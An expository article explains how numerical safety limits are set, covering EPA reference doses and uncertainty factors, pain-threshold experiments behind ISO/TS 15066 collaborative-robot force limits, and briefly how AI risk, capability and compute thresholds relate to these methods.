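# How numerical safety thresholds are derived, from pain studies to AI risk limits

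## The steps from evidence to a numerical limit

A numerical safety threshold is the amount of a hazard that people will permit, such as the newtons of force a robot arm may exert, the milligrams of a chemical allowed per kilogram of body weight, or the radiation dose allowed in a year. Every threshold combines evidence about harm with a decision about how much harm to tolerate, and the balance between them varies considerably by field. Force limits for robots that work beside people draw on tests in which volunteers reported when they began to feel pain. Limits on chemicals rest mostly on animal experiments, and limits on radiation rest mostly on the health records of people who were exposed to it. Some other limits come from accident statistics or convention.

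Safety thresholds are new to artificial intelligence. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) report that 16 companies promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless reduced. Developers had by then begun to define thresholds by what a model can do, but Koessler and colleagues thought it unclear whether such thresholds keep risk to an acceptable level. Knowing how people in older fields set their limits helps in judging the thresholds proposed for AI.

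Most derivations pass through the following eight steps, although people sometimes merge steps or take them without saying so.

| Step | What it involves | Evidence or judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Endpoint | Choose the effect to prevent, such as the onset of pain, a liver lesion or a completed attack | Judgement, informed by evidence on which effects appear at the lowest doses |
| 2. Dose | Choose a quantity that someone can measure and limit | Judgement, informed by evidence on how closely the quantity tracks the endpoint |
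| 3. Data | Record how subjects respond at different doses | Evidence |
| 4. Dose-response curve | Fit a curve relating the dose to the share of subjects affected, or to the size of the effect | Evidence, apart from the choice of curve |
| 5. Point of departure | Take one dose from the data as the starting point | Mixed |
| 6. Margin | Lower that dose to allow for what the data do not show | Judgement, sometimes with data behind the size of the margin |
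| 7. Tolerable risk | Decide how much remaining risk to accept, and at what cost | Judgement |
| 8. Compliance | Measure doses in practice and compare them with the limit | Evidence, once someone has fixed how to sample |

The US Environmental Protection Agency's background paper *Reference Dose (RfD)* (1993) illustrates most of these steps with an invented chemical. Rats receive 0, 1, 5 or 25 milligrams per kilogram of body weight each day for 90 days. At 25 milligrams, they gain 20% less weight than untreated rats and develop fatty livers. At 5 milligrams, they gain 2% less weight, a difference that is statistically significant but that the assessors judge biologically unimportant. They therefore take 5 milligrams as the point of departure (the "no observed adverse effect level"). They apply a factor of 10 because people vary in sensitivity, another 10 because the data come from rats rather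 than people, and another 10 because the study lasted only 90 days. They reduce the combined factor from 1,000 to 800 because the study used an unusually large number of animals. Dividing 5 milligrams by 800 gives a limit of about 0.006 milligrams per kilogram per day.

If the assessors had counted the 2% loss as harm, the starting point would have been 1 milligram and the limit a fifth as high, on the same evidence. The assessors also skip step 4, because they use a tested dose directly. EPA lists ignoring the curve's shape among the weaknesses of this traditional method. The alternative, the benchmark dose, comes from a fitted curve.

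In the same example, people are likely to take in 0.01 milligrams, which exceeds the limit but does not automatically lead to a ban. The responsible official re-examines the data and assumptions, weighs the chemical's benefits, then chooses a legal limit, which may differ from the scientific one. EPA deliberately keeps this step, step 7, separate from the science. One American statute requires an ample margin of safety and another requires protection "to the extent feasible", so a single chemical can have one reference dose and several legal limits. The American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH), a private association, also separates the science from regulatory decisions when it sets workplace exposure limits. According to its *TLV/BEI Position Statement*, its committees consider only health, whereas most governments must also consider cost, technical feasibility and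 whether there is an acceptable way to check compliance.

Some workplace limits apply to the average concentration over an eight-hour day, and others are ceilings that the concentration must never exceed, so two limits with the same number can permit quite different exposures. The type of limit also affects how compliance is checked. ACGIH's *TLV Chemical Substances Introduction* explains that one brief sample can reveal a breach of a ceiling but can't show whether an average limit was met.

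### Natural and regulatory thresholds

The word "threshold" has two meanings that are easily confused. A natural threshold is the dose below which an effect does not increase and above which it does. A regulatory threshold is a limit that someone chose. It may be far below a natural threshold, above one, or set where no natural threshold exists.

Natural thresholds are likely in living things because bodies repair damage and compensate for it. An organ may also have many cells that do the same job, so a chemical has to destroy a large share of them before anything goes wrong. For these reasons, EPA assumes thresholds for most poisons. It has traditionally assumed no threshold for chemicals that cause cancer, because a few molecular events in a single cell could in principle start a tumour.

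Experiments can hardly establish whether a true threshold exists, meaning a dose below which there is no effect. As the dose falls, the effect becomes too small to distinguish from the ordinary variation among untreated subjects, and the shape of the curve below that point stays unknown. *Guidance on the assessment of the biological relevance of data* (Hardy, Benford and colleagues, 2017), written for the European Food Safety Authority, concludes that no experiment can prove the absence of an effect. A good study can support the weaker claim that below some dose the response is too small to matter. A regulator can set a defensible limit on that basis without knowing whether a true threshold exists.

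### Percentiles and the people a limit protects

People differ in sensitivity, so every limit protects some more than others. This variation is usually described by percentiles of the dose at which each person first shows the effect. Half the population reacts at or below the 50th percentile, or median, and one person in twenty reacts at or below the 5th.

In an invented example, the median threshold is 100 units, and about two-thirds of people have thresholds between 67 and 150. The thresholds follow a log-normal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), which Chiu and Slob (2015) use for differences between people in *A Unified Probabilistic Framework for Dose–Response Assessment of Human Health Effects*. The 5th percentile is then 51 units, the 1st percentile is 39, and a dose of 29 units affects one person in a thousand.

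A limit of 100 units barely protects the median person. If everyone receives a dose at that limit, half the population suffers the effect. A limit at the 5th percentile protects far more people but still leaves the most sensitive 5% affected. Protecting four-fifths of that group requires a limit of 39 units, and protecting 49 in 50 of them requires a limit of 29.

Each person in this imaginary population has an exact threshold, but the population's curve rises smoothly, with no visible corner. EPA calls the lowest individual threshold the population threshold, but no study of ordinary size would find the person who has it. Toxicologists have argued for decades about how to interpret this. According to the *State-of-the-Science Workshop Report*, differences between people, existing disease and background exposures together tend to straighten the population curve and hide individual thresholds.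 *Linear low-dose extrapolation for noncancer health effects is the exception* defends the older view on the grounds that pathologists who examine tissue at lower and lower doses see effects become rarer and milder until nothing abnormal remains. The two sides are partly addressing different questions. Observations of tissue bear on whether an organism has a threshold, and they can be right even if a large and varied population shows none.

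Because the curve is smooth, harm does not rise sharply at the limit. With a limit of 51 units, a dose of 50 is lawful and a dose of 52 is a violation, but the share of people affected rises only from 4.4% to 5.3%. ACGIH warns that its values "are not fine lines between safe and dangerous conditions". It expects them to protect "nearly all workers", and accepts that some may suffer serious effects at the limit or even below it. EPA describes its own limits as soft estimates whose uncertainty can span a factor of ten, far more than the gap between 50 and 52. Inspectors still need a sharp limit to decide whether a dose is a violation.

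*A science-based agenda for health-protective chemical assessments and decisions*, a consensus statement, criticizes EPA for treating any exposure below its reference dose as free of risk in practice, although the agency defines that dose as one without "appreciable" risk and has never quantified "appreciable". A committee of the US National Research Council had proposed to address this in *Science and Decisions* (National Academies Press, 2009) by stating what percentage of the population falls above or below a defined acceptable risk, and with how much confidence.

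Chiu and Slob turn this into a calculation. Whoever sets the limit has to choose the size of effect that counts, the share of people who may still experience it, and the degree of confidence required. The result might be the dose at which, with 95% confidence, no more than 1% of people lose over 10% of their body weight. The World Health Organization recommends the same scheme, according to the European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on risk–benefit assessment of foods*. The scheme separates variability from uncertainty, which a single safety factor tends to mix together. Variability is the real difference between one person and the next, and uncertainty is a lack of knowledge, for instance about how wide those differences are. More research can reduce the uncertainty but not the variability.

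### Why zero observed events does not mean zero risk

If a dose makes 2% of animals ill, more than a third of experiments that give it to 50 animals will still end with all 50 healthy. People often call a dose harmless after such a result, and *The Dose Makes the Poison* describes this habit of mistaking "no observed effect" for truly no effect.

If an event has probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. When none occur, the 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%, which is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3, the bound is about 3/n once n is above 30 or so. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 50 trials, the exact bound is 5.8% and the rule gives 6%. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, lists the number of event-free trials needed to bring the bound below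 10% (29 trials), 1% (299) and 0.1% (2,995). Lowering the bound by a factor of ten takes about ten times as many trials.

This matters for step 5 because a small study is less likely to detect an effect at low doses, so it tends to produce a higher "no effect" dose than a large study of the same chemical would. A careless reader may take this weaker evidence as a sign that the chemical is safer. In medicine, the rule of three is standard for side effects that never appeared in a drug trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends also asking how thoroughly the investigators looked, and how many patients they followed and for how long. The rule is valid only if the investigators would have noticed the side effect had it occurred.

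It also assumes that the trials are independent and drawn from the conditions in which people will encounter the hazard. Tests of AI systems often break this assumption. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compares near-zero results that AI developers have published and finds that one developer counted repeated attempts at a single task, while another counted tasks, each attempted thirty times. Neither count can simply replace n in the formula. A "0%" reported without the number of trials is worse, because it may have been rounded down from a count above zero.

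How much a clean record reveals also depends on how common the harm was to begin with. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives the example of using 520 trials to test whether a change has halved a system's rate of harmful output. If the old rate was 1 in 100, 520 clean trials favour a halved rate over an unchanged one by about 14 to 1. If the old rate was 1 in 10,000, the same record favours a halved rate by only 1.03 to 1, which is close to no information.

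### Risk, capability and compute thresholds

Three kinds of threshold are in use or under discussion for AI.

A risk threshold limits the probability and severity of harm. For example, it might cap, in percentage points, how much an AI system may raise the chance that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage. Koessler and colleagues consider this the most principled kind of threshold but the hardest to apply, because estimates of AI risk are still unreliable.

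A capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which a developer commits to stronger safeguards or to stopping. Ability is easier to test than risk, but Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues argue in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) that measuring ability mainly shows whether harm is possible and often leaves out factors outside the model that affect how likely it is.

A compute threshold is a limit or legal trigger based on the number of operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act, for example, classes a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Computation is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger, partly because better methods can produce the same ability with less computation. Koessler and colleagues and *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) therefore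 both recommend using it as a first filter to find models that need closer examination.

In the eight steps, computation and capability are candidates for the dose, and a risk threshold is the decision about tolerable risk, expressed as a number. Koessler and colleagues suggest working backwards from a risk threshold to a capability threshold by deciding how much risk is acceptable, modelling how a capability could lead to harm, and finding the level of capability at which the risk would exceed the limit. This last step requires some knowledge of how harm rises with capability. For a chemical, a dose-response curve provides the equivalent information.

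## Experiments on volunteers: pain and the force limits of collaborative robots

Factories traditionally keep people away from moving robots. A collaborative robot shares its workspace with people, so it will occasionally bump into someone or squeeze a hand against a table, and whoever installs it needs to know how hard it may push. For this hazard, unlike most, researchers can measure a dose-response curve on people. They press on a volunteer's body with increasing force until the volunteer reports pain, then repeat the test on other people and body parts.

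The best-known limits appear in *Robots and robotic devices* (2016), a technical specification from the International Organization for Standardization usually called ISO/TS 15066. One of the four protective methods it describes, power and force limiting, allows contact but caps its strength. An annex lists the caps for 29 points on the body, with separate limits for pinching (slow clamping contact) and impact (a brief blow from which the body can recoil).

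Each kind of contact also has both a force limit and a pressure limit, because a narrow edge hurts more than a broad pad pressed with the same force. *Human-Robot Collaboration* (Behrens and Pliske, 2019), the final report on tests at the Fraunhofer Institute for Factory Operation and Automation in Magdeburg, describes how the two limits combine. Over a small contact area, the permitted force is the pressure limit multiplied by the area. Once that product reaches the force limit, the permitted force stops increasing with area. On the back of the non-dominant hand, ISO/TS 15066 allows 190 newtons per square centimetre and 140 newtons in total, about the weight of 14 kilograms. The pressure limit therefore applies to contact areas below roughly 0.7 square centimetres, and the force limit to larger ones.

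### Literature estimates and the Mainz study

The research institute of the German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV) searched publications and databases for injury data and set the earliest limits for impact, pinching and pressure on a simple model of the body, according to DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements*. DGUV's *Pain threshold map* adds that some of these values came from "random laboratory tests" and that they served only as guidelines.

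There was little relevant research. KAN, the German commission that represents occupational safety in standard-setting, commissioned the Fraunhofer institute to review research published in German and English since 1945 (KAN 2014). The reviewers searched 245 databases and assessed 1,036 papers. They found specific relations between load and injury in 100 of them, and judged only 37 relevant to collaborative robots. They also found no physical quantity that could serve as a limit for every kind of load and every part of the body. *Collision and injury criteria when working with collaborative robots* (2012), which Britain's Health and Safety Executive funded and published, had already examined the evidence behind the draft ISO limits.

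DGUV therefore paid for new measurements at the University of Mainz. DGUV's *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body* summarizes the study, which covered 100 healthy adults aged 18 to 66, including 57 men and 40 metalworkers. The researchers fixed each volunteer in position and pressed a square plunger, 14 by 14 millimetres with rounded edges, against 29 points on the body. The force rose by 2 to 5 newtons per second until the volunteer pushed a button when the pressure became painful. A film on the plunger recorded how the pressure was distributed. The researchers measured every point three times.

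Pain thresholds varied widely between people. At the chewing muscle, the median volunteer felt pain at 15 newtons, but a tenth felt it at 9 or less and another tenth only at 26 or more. At the pad of the index finger, the corresponding figures were 58, 35 and 102 newtons. Men and metalworkers had higher thresholds, and age made little difference.

The Mainz researchers saw 16 small bruises in 12,047 measurements. The rate per person is less reassuring, since 10 of the 100 volunteers, each of whom controlled the button, were bruised. All the bruises appeared in the second round of measurements or later, so repeated pressing on the same spots may have contributed. DGUV concludes that pain thresholds are a safe limit for healthy people at the points tested, but warns that the results do not readily apply to people who are ill.

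The standards committee took only one of its four sets of limits, the pressure limits for pinching, from the Mainz experiment, which was designed for the purpose. DGUV's *Human mechanical strain limits (pain thresholds)* (2015) describes how the drafters selected specific values from the distribution, and Behrens and Pliske identify these as the 75th percentile. The force limits for pinching with a blunt surface and the limits for impact remained estimates from the literature. According to *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety in worker-robot collaborative operations*, a later Korean study, the drafters obtained the impact force limits by doubling the pinching limits.

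The committee chose the onset of pain as the endpoint for several reasons. ISO/TS 15066 treats any unintended contact as a hazard and rules out even slight injuries. Pain is the first measurable stage beyond discomfort, and volunteers can reach it many times and stop each test themselves. Direct evidence on minor injuries was much scarcer. Tests on cadavers and animals usually involve loads heavy enough to kill, so they provide little information about bruises, and only one pilot study had looked for the onset of injury in several volunteers.

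In practice, the endpoint varies. DGUV describes limits based on either pain or the onset of injury (swelling or a small bruise), depending on the risk of collision in the workplace. The Korean study also describes the ISO impact limits as relating to injury. In KAN's review, the Fraunhofer researchers proposed classing contact below the pain threshold as "harmless" and contact above it as a possible minor injury that heals without treatment. KAN preferred to define the classes by measured load, because pain is only an effect of the load.

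Limits play a smaller part in protecting the head. *ISO/TS 15066, Robots and robotic devices*, a summary for machine builders, explains that designers must prevent contact with the skull, forehead, eyes, ears, face and larynx whenever reasonably practicable.

### The Fraunhofer tests

Between 2015 and 2019, the Fraunhofer institute worked to replace the estimates with measurements. Its researchers, together with physicians from the University of Magdeburg, tested 112 volunteers of working age, in five groups because the funding arrived in stages. They collected about 29,000 observations at 28 of the 29 points.

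For pinching, the researchers used the same kind of algometer (a device that applies a measured force to the body) as the Mainz team. An operator turned a hand crank that advanced a rod by about a millimetre a second, and the volunteer held a switch to release the rod at the first sign of pain. For impact, the operator swung a pendulum against the body, raising the speed in steps of 0.05 metres per second, or 0.01 for the head, until the volunteer said "stop". The pendulum weighed about 16 kilograms in one series and 6 in the other, roughly the range of moving mass a person would feel when hit by a collaborative robot.

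The researchers could not increase the force of a blow partway through, so the pendulum tests showed only that the pain threshold lay between the last painless blow and the first painful one. They used the midpoint. They strapped the body part in place and gave volunteers sleep masks and headphones playing nature sounds, because people who see a blow coming tense their muscles. Each machine had either a copy of the Mainz plunger or a foam disc 30 millimetres across, which spread the force evenly and represented a blunt robot surface.

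The physicians at first allowed tests only on the arms, legs and a few sturdy points on the trunk. They allowed tests on the head, chest and abdomen after those results had shown that pain begins well below the loads that cause injury. They ruled out the neck muscle because nerves that control vital functions run close to it and a volunteer might lose consciousness and fall.

The limits for the neck are therefore estimates. In their 2019 report, Behrens and Pliske set them at 1.1 times those for the chewing muscle, because the Mainz force data for the two sites had similar distributions. In a later analysis, the Fraunhofer group set them at 1.2 times those for the temple. This is the ratio of the average Mainz pressures at the neck and temple (21.7 and 17.9 newtons per square centimetre). For blunt pinching, the first method gives a limit of 60 newtons and the second gives 70. Both methods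 assume that a ratio found by pressing slowly with a small plunger also holds for blunt surfaces and for blows.

People tolerated more force from a blow than from a slow squeeze at every point tested, but how much more depended heavily on the body part. In Behrens and Pliske's table of blunt-contact limits, the impact limit is 1.1 times the pinching limit at the temple, 1.2 times at the breastbone, and up to 2.8 times at the end joint of the forefinger. The ISO drafters set the impact limit at twice the pinching limit, which is therefore too high for the head and much of the trunk and too low for the fingers.

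Men had higher thresholds than women at 13 of the 23 points where both sexes were tested (counting the two hands together). The researchers treated a difference as real only if it was statistically significant in at least two of the four kinds of test. The lack of such a difference at a point is weak evidence that the sexes have equal thresholds there, because detecting a sex difference reliably takes about 41 men and 41 women, and the largest group had 28 men and 13 women. The Fraunhofer data did not reproduce the Mainz finding about metalworkers, since industrial workers and others had similar thresholds.

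No volunteer was injured, even slightly. The rule of three would put the chance of injury below about 0.01% per test if the 29,000 trials were independent, but they came from 112 people. Counting people instead of trials gives an upper bound of about 2.6% per person. A more basic weakness of this record as evidence for a limit is that every volunteer stopped at their own pain threshold. Contact at the legal limit therefore exposes a worker with a low threshold to a greater load than any similarly sensitive volunteer experienced.

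### The choice of the 75th percentile

The Fraunhofer group fitted a log-logistic curve to the thresholds at each point. It resembles the log-normal curve, with slightly heavier tails. Where sex makes no difference, the force at which a share q of people already report pain is

limit = exp(b₀) × (q / (1 − q))^a

The constant b₀ is the natural logarithm of the median threshold, and a describes how widely thresholds vary between people. For blunt pinching on the back of the hand, b₀ is 4.67 and a is 0.28, so the median is exp(4.67), or 107 newtons. At the 75th percentile, q / (1 − q) is 3, and 3 raised to the power 0.28 is 1.36, so the threshold is 107 × 1.36, or 145 newtons. Other choices of q give very different limits from the same data.

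| Share of people who report pain at or below the limit | Limit for the back of the hand (newtons) |
|---|---|
| 1% | 29 |
| 5% | 47 |
| 25% | 78 |
| 50% | 107 |
| 75% | 145 |
| 95% | 243 |

About three quarters of people feel pain at a limit set at the 75th percentile of pain thresholds, so the limit keeps only the least sensitive quarter free of pain. The figure is easily misread to mean that the limit protects three quarters of workers. A limit that kept 95% of people free of pain would be 47 newtons, about a third as high. The robot limits start above the median pain threshold and include no equivalent of the uncertainty factors by which toxicologists divide a dose to protect sensitive people.

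Even the 75th percentile is known only roughly. Its 95% confidence interval on the back of the hand runs from 116 to 184 newtons.

Where sex makes a difference, the model adds a term for the share of men in the workforce, which the Fraunhofer group assumed to be 70%. This gives a blunt pinching limit of about 80 newtons at the breastbone. The fitted curves imply that roughly 93% of women and 61% of men would report pain at that force. A factory that employs mostly women would need a lower limit to reach the same percentile.

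The sources offer little justification for the 75th percentile. The Fraunhofer researchers adopted it because the Mainz-based limits in ISO/TS 15066 already used it. The Korean impact study defends it because few mild injuries occurred in its tests, in which 37 young men received blows to the upper arm and thigh. But those men also stopped at their own thresholds, so the tests do not show what happens when everyone receives a load at the 75th percentile. The choice makes more sense as a compromise that keeps robots fast enough to be useful while forbidding loads likely to injure.

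### Disagreement between laboratories

To check their method against the Mainz study, the Fraunhofer researchers tested a control group of 11 people with the same plunger. The Mainz 90th-percentile pressures averaged about 2.8 times those of the control group, after adjustment for the share of men. The gap was greatest at the abdominal muscle, where the Mainz value was 335 newtons per square centimetre and the control group's was 49, a ratio of 6.8. At bony points such as the pelvis and forehead, the two laboratories' results were nearly the same.

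A 90th percentile estimated from eleven people is imprecise, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap this large and consistent. A separate Korean study pressed the same kind of plunger against 90 men at 15 points. Its pressures averaged only about 1.2 times the control group's when the comparison used values for men, though individual points differed considerably in both directions.

Behrens and Pliske found that average pain thresholds differed much less between Mainz and Magdeburg when measured as total force than when measured as peak pressure. If the Mainz volunteers had been unusually tough, or had waited longer before pressing the button, their force thresholds should have been higher as well. Any error therefore probably lies in how one of the laboratories measured or processed pressure.

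The abdomen illustrates why the Fraunhofer group suspects the Mainz figures. Mainz reported a force threshold there of only 36 newtons. Over the plunger's face of 1.96 square centimetres, this averages about 18 newtons per square centimetre, so a peak of 335 would be some 18 times the average. Such a peak is surprising because soft tissue tends to spread a load. However, the Mainz team of Geissler, Letzel and colleagues report in *Pressure pain thresholds* that pressures on soft tissue were higher around the corners of the plunger, and they advise caution in interpreting peak pressures at the abdomen, breastbone, forehead and spine.

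One possible cause is the treatment of missing data. The pressure film did not completely cover the plunger's rounded edges, where Geissler and colleagues saw the highest pressures, and both laboratories filled the gaps by interpolating from neighbouring readings. The Fraunhofer group scaled its estimates so that the pressures added up to the measured force, which tends to lower the peaks. The group found no account of whether the Mainz team had validated its interpolation, and it could not validate its own method because the budget ran out before it could finish a computer simulation of the plunger.

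The pressures that the Mainz team published in 2019 as 80th percentiles also seem to be mislabelled, because they are identical to those it had given as 90th percentiles in an earlier report. The Fraunhofer group treated them as 90th percentiles when it calculated the ratios above, so a wrong label cannot explain the remaining gap. It could still mislead anyone who derives a limit from the published table.

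The disputed limits are the only ones in ISO/TS 15066 that came from a dedicated experiment. For pinching at the abdomen, the specification uses the Mainz value of 140 newtons per square centimetre, while Behrens and Pliske propose 40. They measured a limit of 50 for impact at the same point, so keeping the Mainz value would allow almost three times as much pressure in a slow squeeze as in a blow, contrary to the pattern in the rest of the data. They recommend replacing the Mainz limits.

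In a further Korean study, *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds in Physical Contact Situations*, Han, Park and colleagues (2022) tested 40 men in their twenties at all 29 points. Each man signalled when the pressure became painful and again when he could bear no more. The table compares the 75th percentiles from the two laboratories with the ISO limits for blunt pinching, all in newtons. The values from Behrens and Pliske are taken directly from the data, before the later adjustment for a mostly male workforce.

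| Body point | ISO/TS 15066 limit | Pain onset, Behrens and Pliske | Pain onset, Han and colleagues | Maximum bearable pain, Han and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chewing muscle | 65 | 50 | 36 | 110 |
| Breastbone | 140 | 90 | 50 | 246 |
| Abdomen | 110 | 60 | 37 | 149 |
| Pelvis | 180 | 100 | 67 | 178 |
| Back of the non-dominant hand | 140 | 140 | 96 | 460 |
| Thigh | 220 | 160 | 87 | 261 |
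| Shin | 130 | 150 | 94 | 384 |

The two laboratories' results differ here too, by almost a factor of two at the thigh, and differences in age, sex and the shape of the blunt probe may all contribute. But both found that pain began well below the ISO limits at the breastbone, abdomen and pelvis. At the pelvis, the ISO limit slightly exceeds the force at which three quarters of the Korean men had reached the most pain they could bear. If pain onset is the endpoint, the literature estimates were reasonable for the hand but too high for much of the trunk.

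### The limits since 2016

ISO/TS 15066 notes that its values are expected "to evolve in future editions". Most of its requirements have since moved into ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the second edition of ISO 10218-2, which covers complete robot installations. The new edition drops the term "collaborative robot" because only a particular application can be designed and tested as collaborative. For example, the same arm may be harmless carrying a box of tissues but dangerous carrying a knife.

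The limits are in Annex M of the new standard. Like the 2016 annex, it is "informative", which in ISO's usage means that it gives guidance but sets no requirements. An installer can depart from the numbers, although the main text has a clause on verifying biomechanical limits.

Work on the values continues separately. ISO listed ISO/TS 15066 for revision in June 2025. *Collaborative Safety*, an entry in the project list of DIN, the German standards institute, gives 23 June 2025 as the project start date for ISO 15066-1, which is devoted to biomechanical thresholds and data. DGUV has submitted the Fraunhofer results to the relevant committees.

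### From a force limit to a speed limit

A robot's controller can regulate speed more easily than the force of a collision that has not yet happened, so the annex to ISO/TS 15066 includes a way to convert one into the other. It treats the body part as a mass behind a spring. When the robot strikes, the energy of their relative motion, ½μv², compresses the spring until it has stored F²/2k. Setting the two equal gives the highest permissible speed:

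v = F / √(μk)

Here F is the force limit, k is the stiffness of the body part, and μ is the reduced mass, m₁m₂ / (m₁ + m₂), where m₁ is the mass of the body part and m₂ is the effective moving mass of the robot.

For the chest, the specification gives an effective mass of 40 kilograms and a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre, or 25,000 newtons per metre. Its impact limit is 280 newtons, twice the pinching limit of 140. If the robot's effective mass is 10 kilograms, μ is 400 / 50, or 8 kilograms. The square root of 8 × 25,000 is 447, so the speed limit is 280 / 447, or 0.63 metres per second, about half walking pace.

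The robot's permitted speed is proportional to the force limit, so any dispute about the limit is also about how fast the robot may move. The Fraunhofer group proposes 110 newtons for a blunt impact on the breastbone, which would slow the same robot to 0.25 metres per second. A limit at the 5th percentile of the Fraunhofer curve would be about 35 newtons, reducing the speed to 0.08 metres per second. Extra mass matters less, since doubling the robot's mass to 20 kilograms lowers the original speed from 0.63 to 0.49 metres per second.

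The spring model is a simplification, because real tissue stiffens as it compresses and absorbs some of the energy, and a person who is free to move responds to an impact differently from one who is strapped in place. In the Korean impact study, whose volunteers were free to recoil, force rose more steeply with speed than in the Fraunhofer tests and people tolerated higher forces, although the broader contact surfaces may explain part of the difference. Installers therefore also measure real collisions, and DGUV's institute has built an instrument for this that imitates the body's mechanical properties.

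### Whether pain is the right endpoint

Critics argue that the pain limits protect people from something trivial and make robots too slow to be worth installing. The Fraunhofer researchers also expect limits based on pain to lead to slow robots. They cite early studies in which bruising or swelling began at about three times the load that caused pain, and they have called for a wider debate about allowing loads closer to the onset of injury.

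Han and colleagues go further and suggest maximum bearable pain as the criterion. They found only minor bruising in a few volunteers, and a specialist judged that none needed hospital treatment. But they too report the 75th percentile, so a limit set at their values would expose three quarters of people like their volunteers to at least as much pain as they could bear. The volunteers could also stop the test when they chose, which a worker caught by a robot may not be able to do.

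The argument for keeping pain as the endpoint is that researchers know little about the loads that cause minor injuries. The threefold ratio comes from a handful of studies and describes typical loads, but people vary widely. Suppose, for illustration, that each person bruises at three times their own pain threshold. On the back of the hand, a force at the 145-newton limit would then bruise everyone whose pain threshold is below 48 newtons, about 5% or 6% of people on the Fraunhofer curve. The gap between pain and injury already serves as the safety margin for sensitive people, and raising the limit would use it up. If the limit were tripled to 435 newtons, a force at the limit would, on the same assumption, bruise three quarters of people.

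The margin also has to cover people and points on the body that no one tested. All the volunteers were healthy adults of working age. Pain thresholds vary even within small areas of skin, so a limit measured at one point may not hold a few centimetres away.

Mood, attention and expectation all affect when a person reports pain, and better data will not remove this drawback. Bruising is more objective, but a study to find its threshold must injure volunteers. Pain will therefore probably remain the better-measured endpoint, even if a future standard uses injury to set the limit.

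The objection about speed is also weaker against the existing limits than against the proposed ones. The ISO limit for a blow to the chest is 280 newtons, about 2.5 times the 110 newtons that the Fraunhofer group proposes. When the group tested blunt impacts to the breastbone on 20 volunteers, it recorded no threshold above 240 newtons. At least for the chest, robots that comply with ISO/TS 15066 may already operate nearer to the onset of bruising than to the onset of pain. Adopting the measured pain limits would slow these robots considerably, so the choice of endpoint matters more now than it did when the limits were estimates.

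Another ISO committee has drafted limits that depend on how often contact occurs. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), a draft report on moving machine parts, sets one group of limits below the pain threshold for contact of any frequency. A second, higher group is for contact that the same person experiences at most once a day, and these limits allow some risk of minor bruising. The draft covers the body up to the shoulders, and its pinching limits are 22 newtons for frequent contact and 43 newtons for rare contact. Even the higher figure is less than a third of what ISO/TS 15066 allows at the chest. ISO has since referred the draft back to the committee.

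## Experiments on animals: exposure limits in toxicology

Because researchers may not give people enough of a chemical to damage their livers, most exposure limits for chemicals start from experiments on animals. Toxicologists can continue these experiments until harm appears, so they do not need a warning sign such as the pain that volunteers report in pressure studies. They must then work out how a dose that harms rats would affect people, who are larger, live longer and differ far more from one another.

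EPA's invented example followed the traditional method. For every harmful effect, assessors find the highest dose at which they cannot detect it. The lowest of these doses is the study's no observed adverse effect level, or NOAEL (Hardy, Benford and colleagues, 2017, *Update: use of the benchmark dose approach in risk assessment*). Assessors then divide the NOAEL by uncertainty factors whose product is usually 100. The result is called an acceptable daily intake for food additives and pesticide residues, a tolerable daily intake for contaminants, and a reference dose at EPA.

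Assessors must judge which changes count as harm, as with the 2% weight loss in EPA's example, so they can disagree about a NOAEL. Hardy and colleagues cite ractopamine, a veterinary drug on which European and international experts reached different decisions.

### The factor of 100

Lehman and Fitzhugh of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed dividing by 100 in 1954. *Dispelling urban myths about default uncertainty factors in chemical risk assessment* (Martin, Scholze and Kortenkamp, 2013) describes the number as arbitrary and traces its later history. In 1957, a joint expert committee of two United Nations agencies judged that dividing by 100 gave an adequate margin of safety. The committee meant the margin to cover differences between species, the far greater number of people exposed than animals tested, human disease, the difficulty of estimating what people eat, and the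 possibility that additives strengthen one another's effects.

By the early 1980s, toxicologists had reinterpreted the factor of 100 as 10 for the difference between animals and people, multiplied by 10 for differences among people. The factor was already in use before this explanation, so the explanation can't be how it was derived. It also left no allowance for mixtures of chemicals. In 1981, an international meeting on pesticide residues decided that interactions between chemicals required no change to the method, because the possible combinations were unlimited and data were scarce.

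In 1993, the toxicologist Renwick split each factor of 10 into two parts, one for toxicokinetics (how much of a chemical reaches the body's tissues and how long it stays there) and one for toxicodynamics (how strongly the tissues react). In the version that an international chemical safety programme adopted a year later, the species factor is 4 × 2.5 and the human factor is 3.16 × 3.16.

The split lets assessors replace one part with measurements and keep the rest. If data showed that people clear a chemical exactly as rats do, the 4 would become 1 and the total would fall from 100 to 25. European assessors have replaced parts of the default in this way for several food additives, including phosphates and sulphites.

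Renwick worked from data on a few medicines and sweeteners. According to Martin and colleagues, Renwick admitted that these data could support a factor of 10 for species differences in toxicokinetics alone, but chose values that multiplied to 100. Adopting these values therefore "would not require a cataclysmic re-evaluation of all possible toxicants".

### How well the factors fit the data

Species differ in their sensitivity to chemicals partly because of body size. Small animals use more energy per kilogram and often clear chemicals faster, so they tend to tolerate higher doses per kilogram. Scaling by energy use implies that people are about 7 times as sensitive as mice, 4 times as sensitive as rats and 1.4 times as sensitive as dogs. A factor of 10 therefore leaves a margin for other species differences of about 7 when the data come from dogs, 2.5 for rats and only 1.4 for mice.

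Individual chemicals depart widely from these averages. Martin and colleagues cite a comparison of 61 cancer drugs. For 37% of them, the dose that killed a tenth of mice was more than ten times the highest dose patients could tolerate. The share was 19% for rats and 3% for dogs. Cancer drugs are an imperfect guide to food contaminants because doctors usually inject them, the patients are very ill, and the "tolerable" dose causes side effects in some patients.

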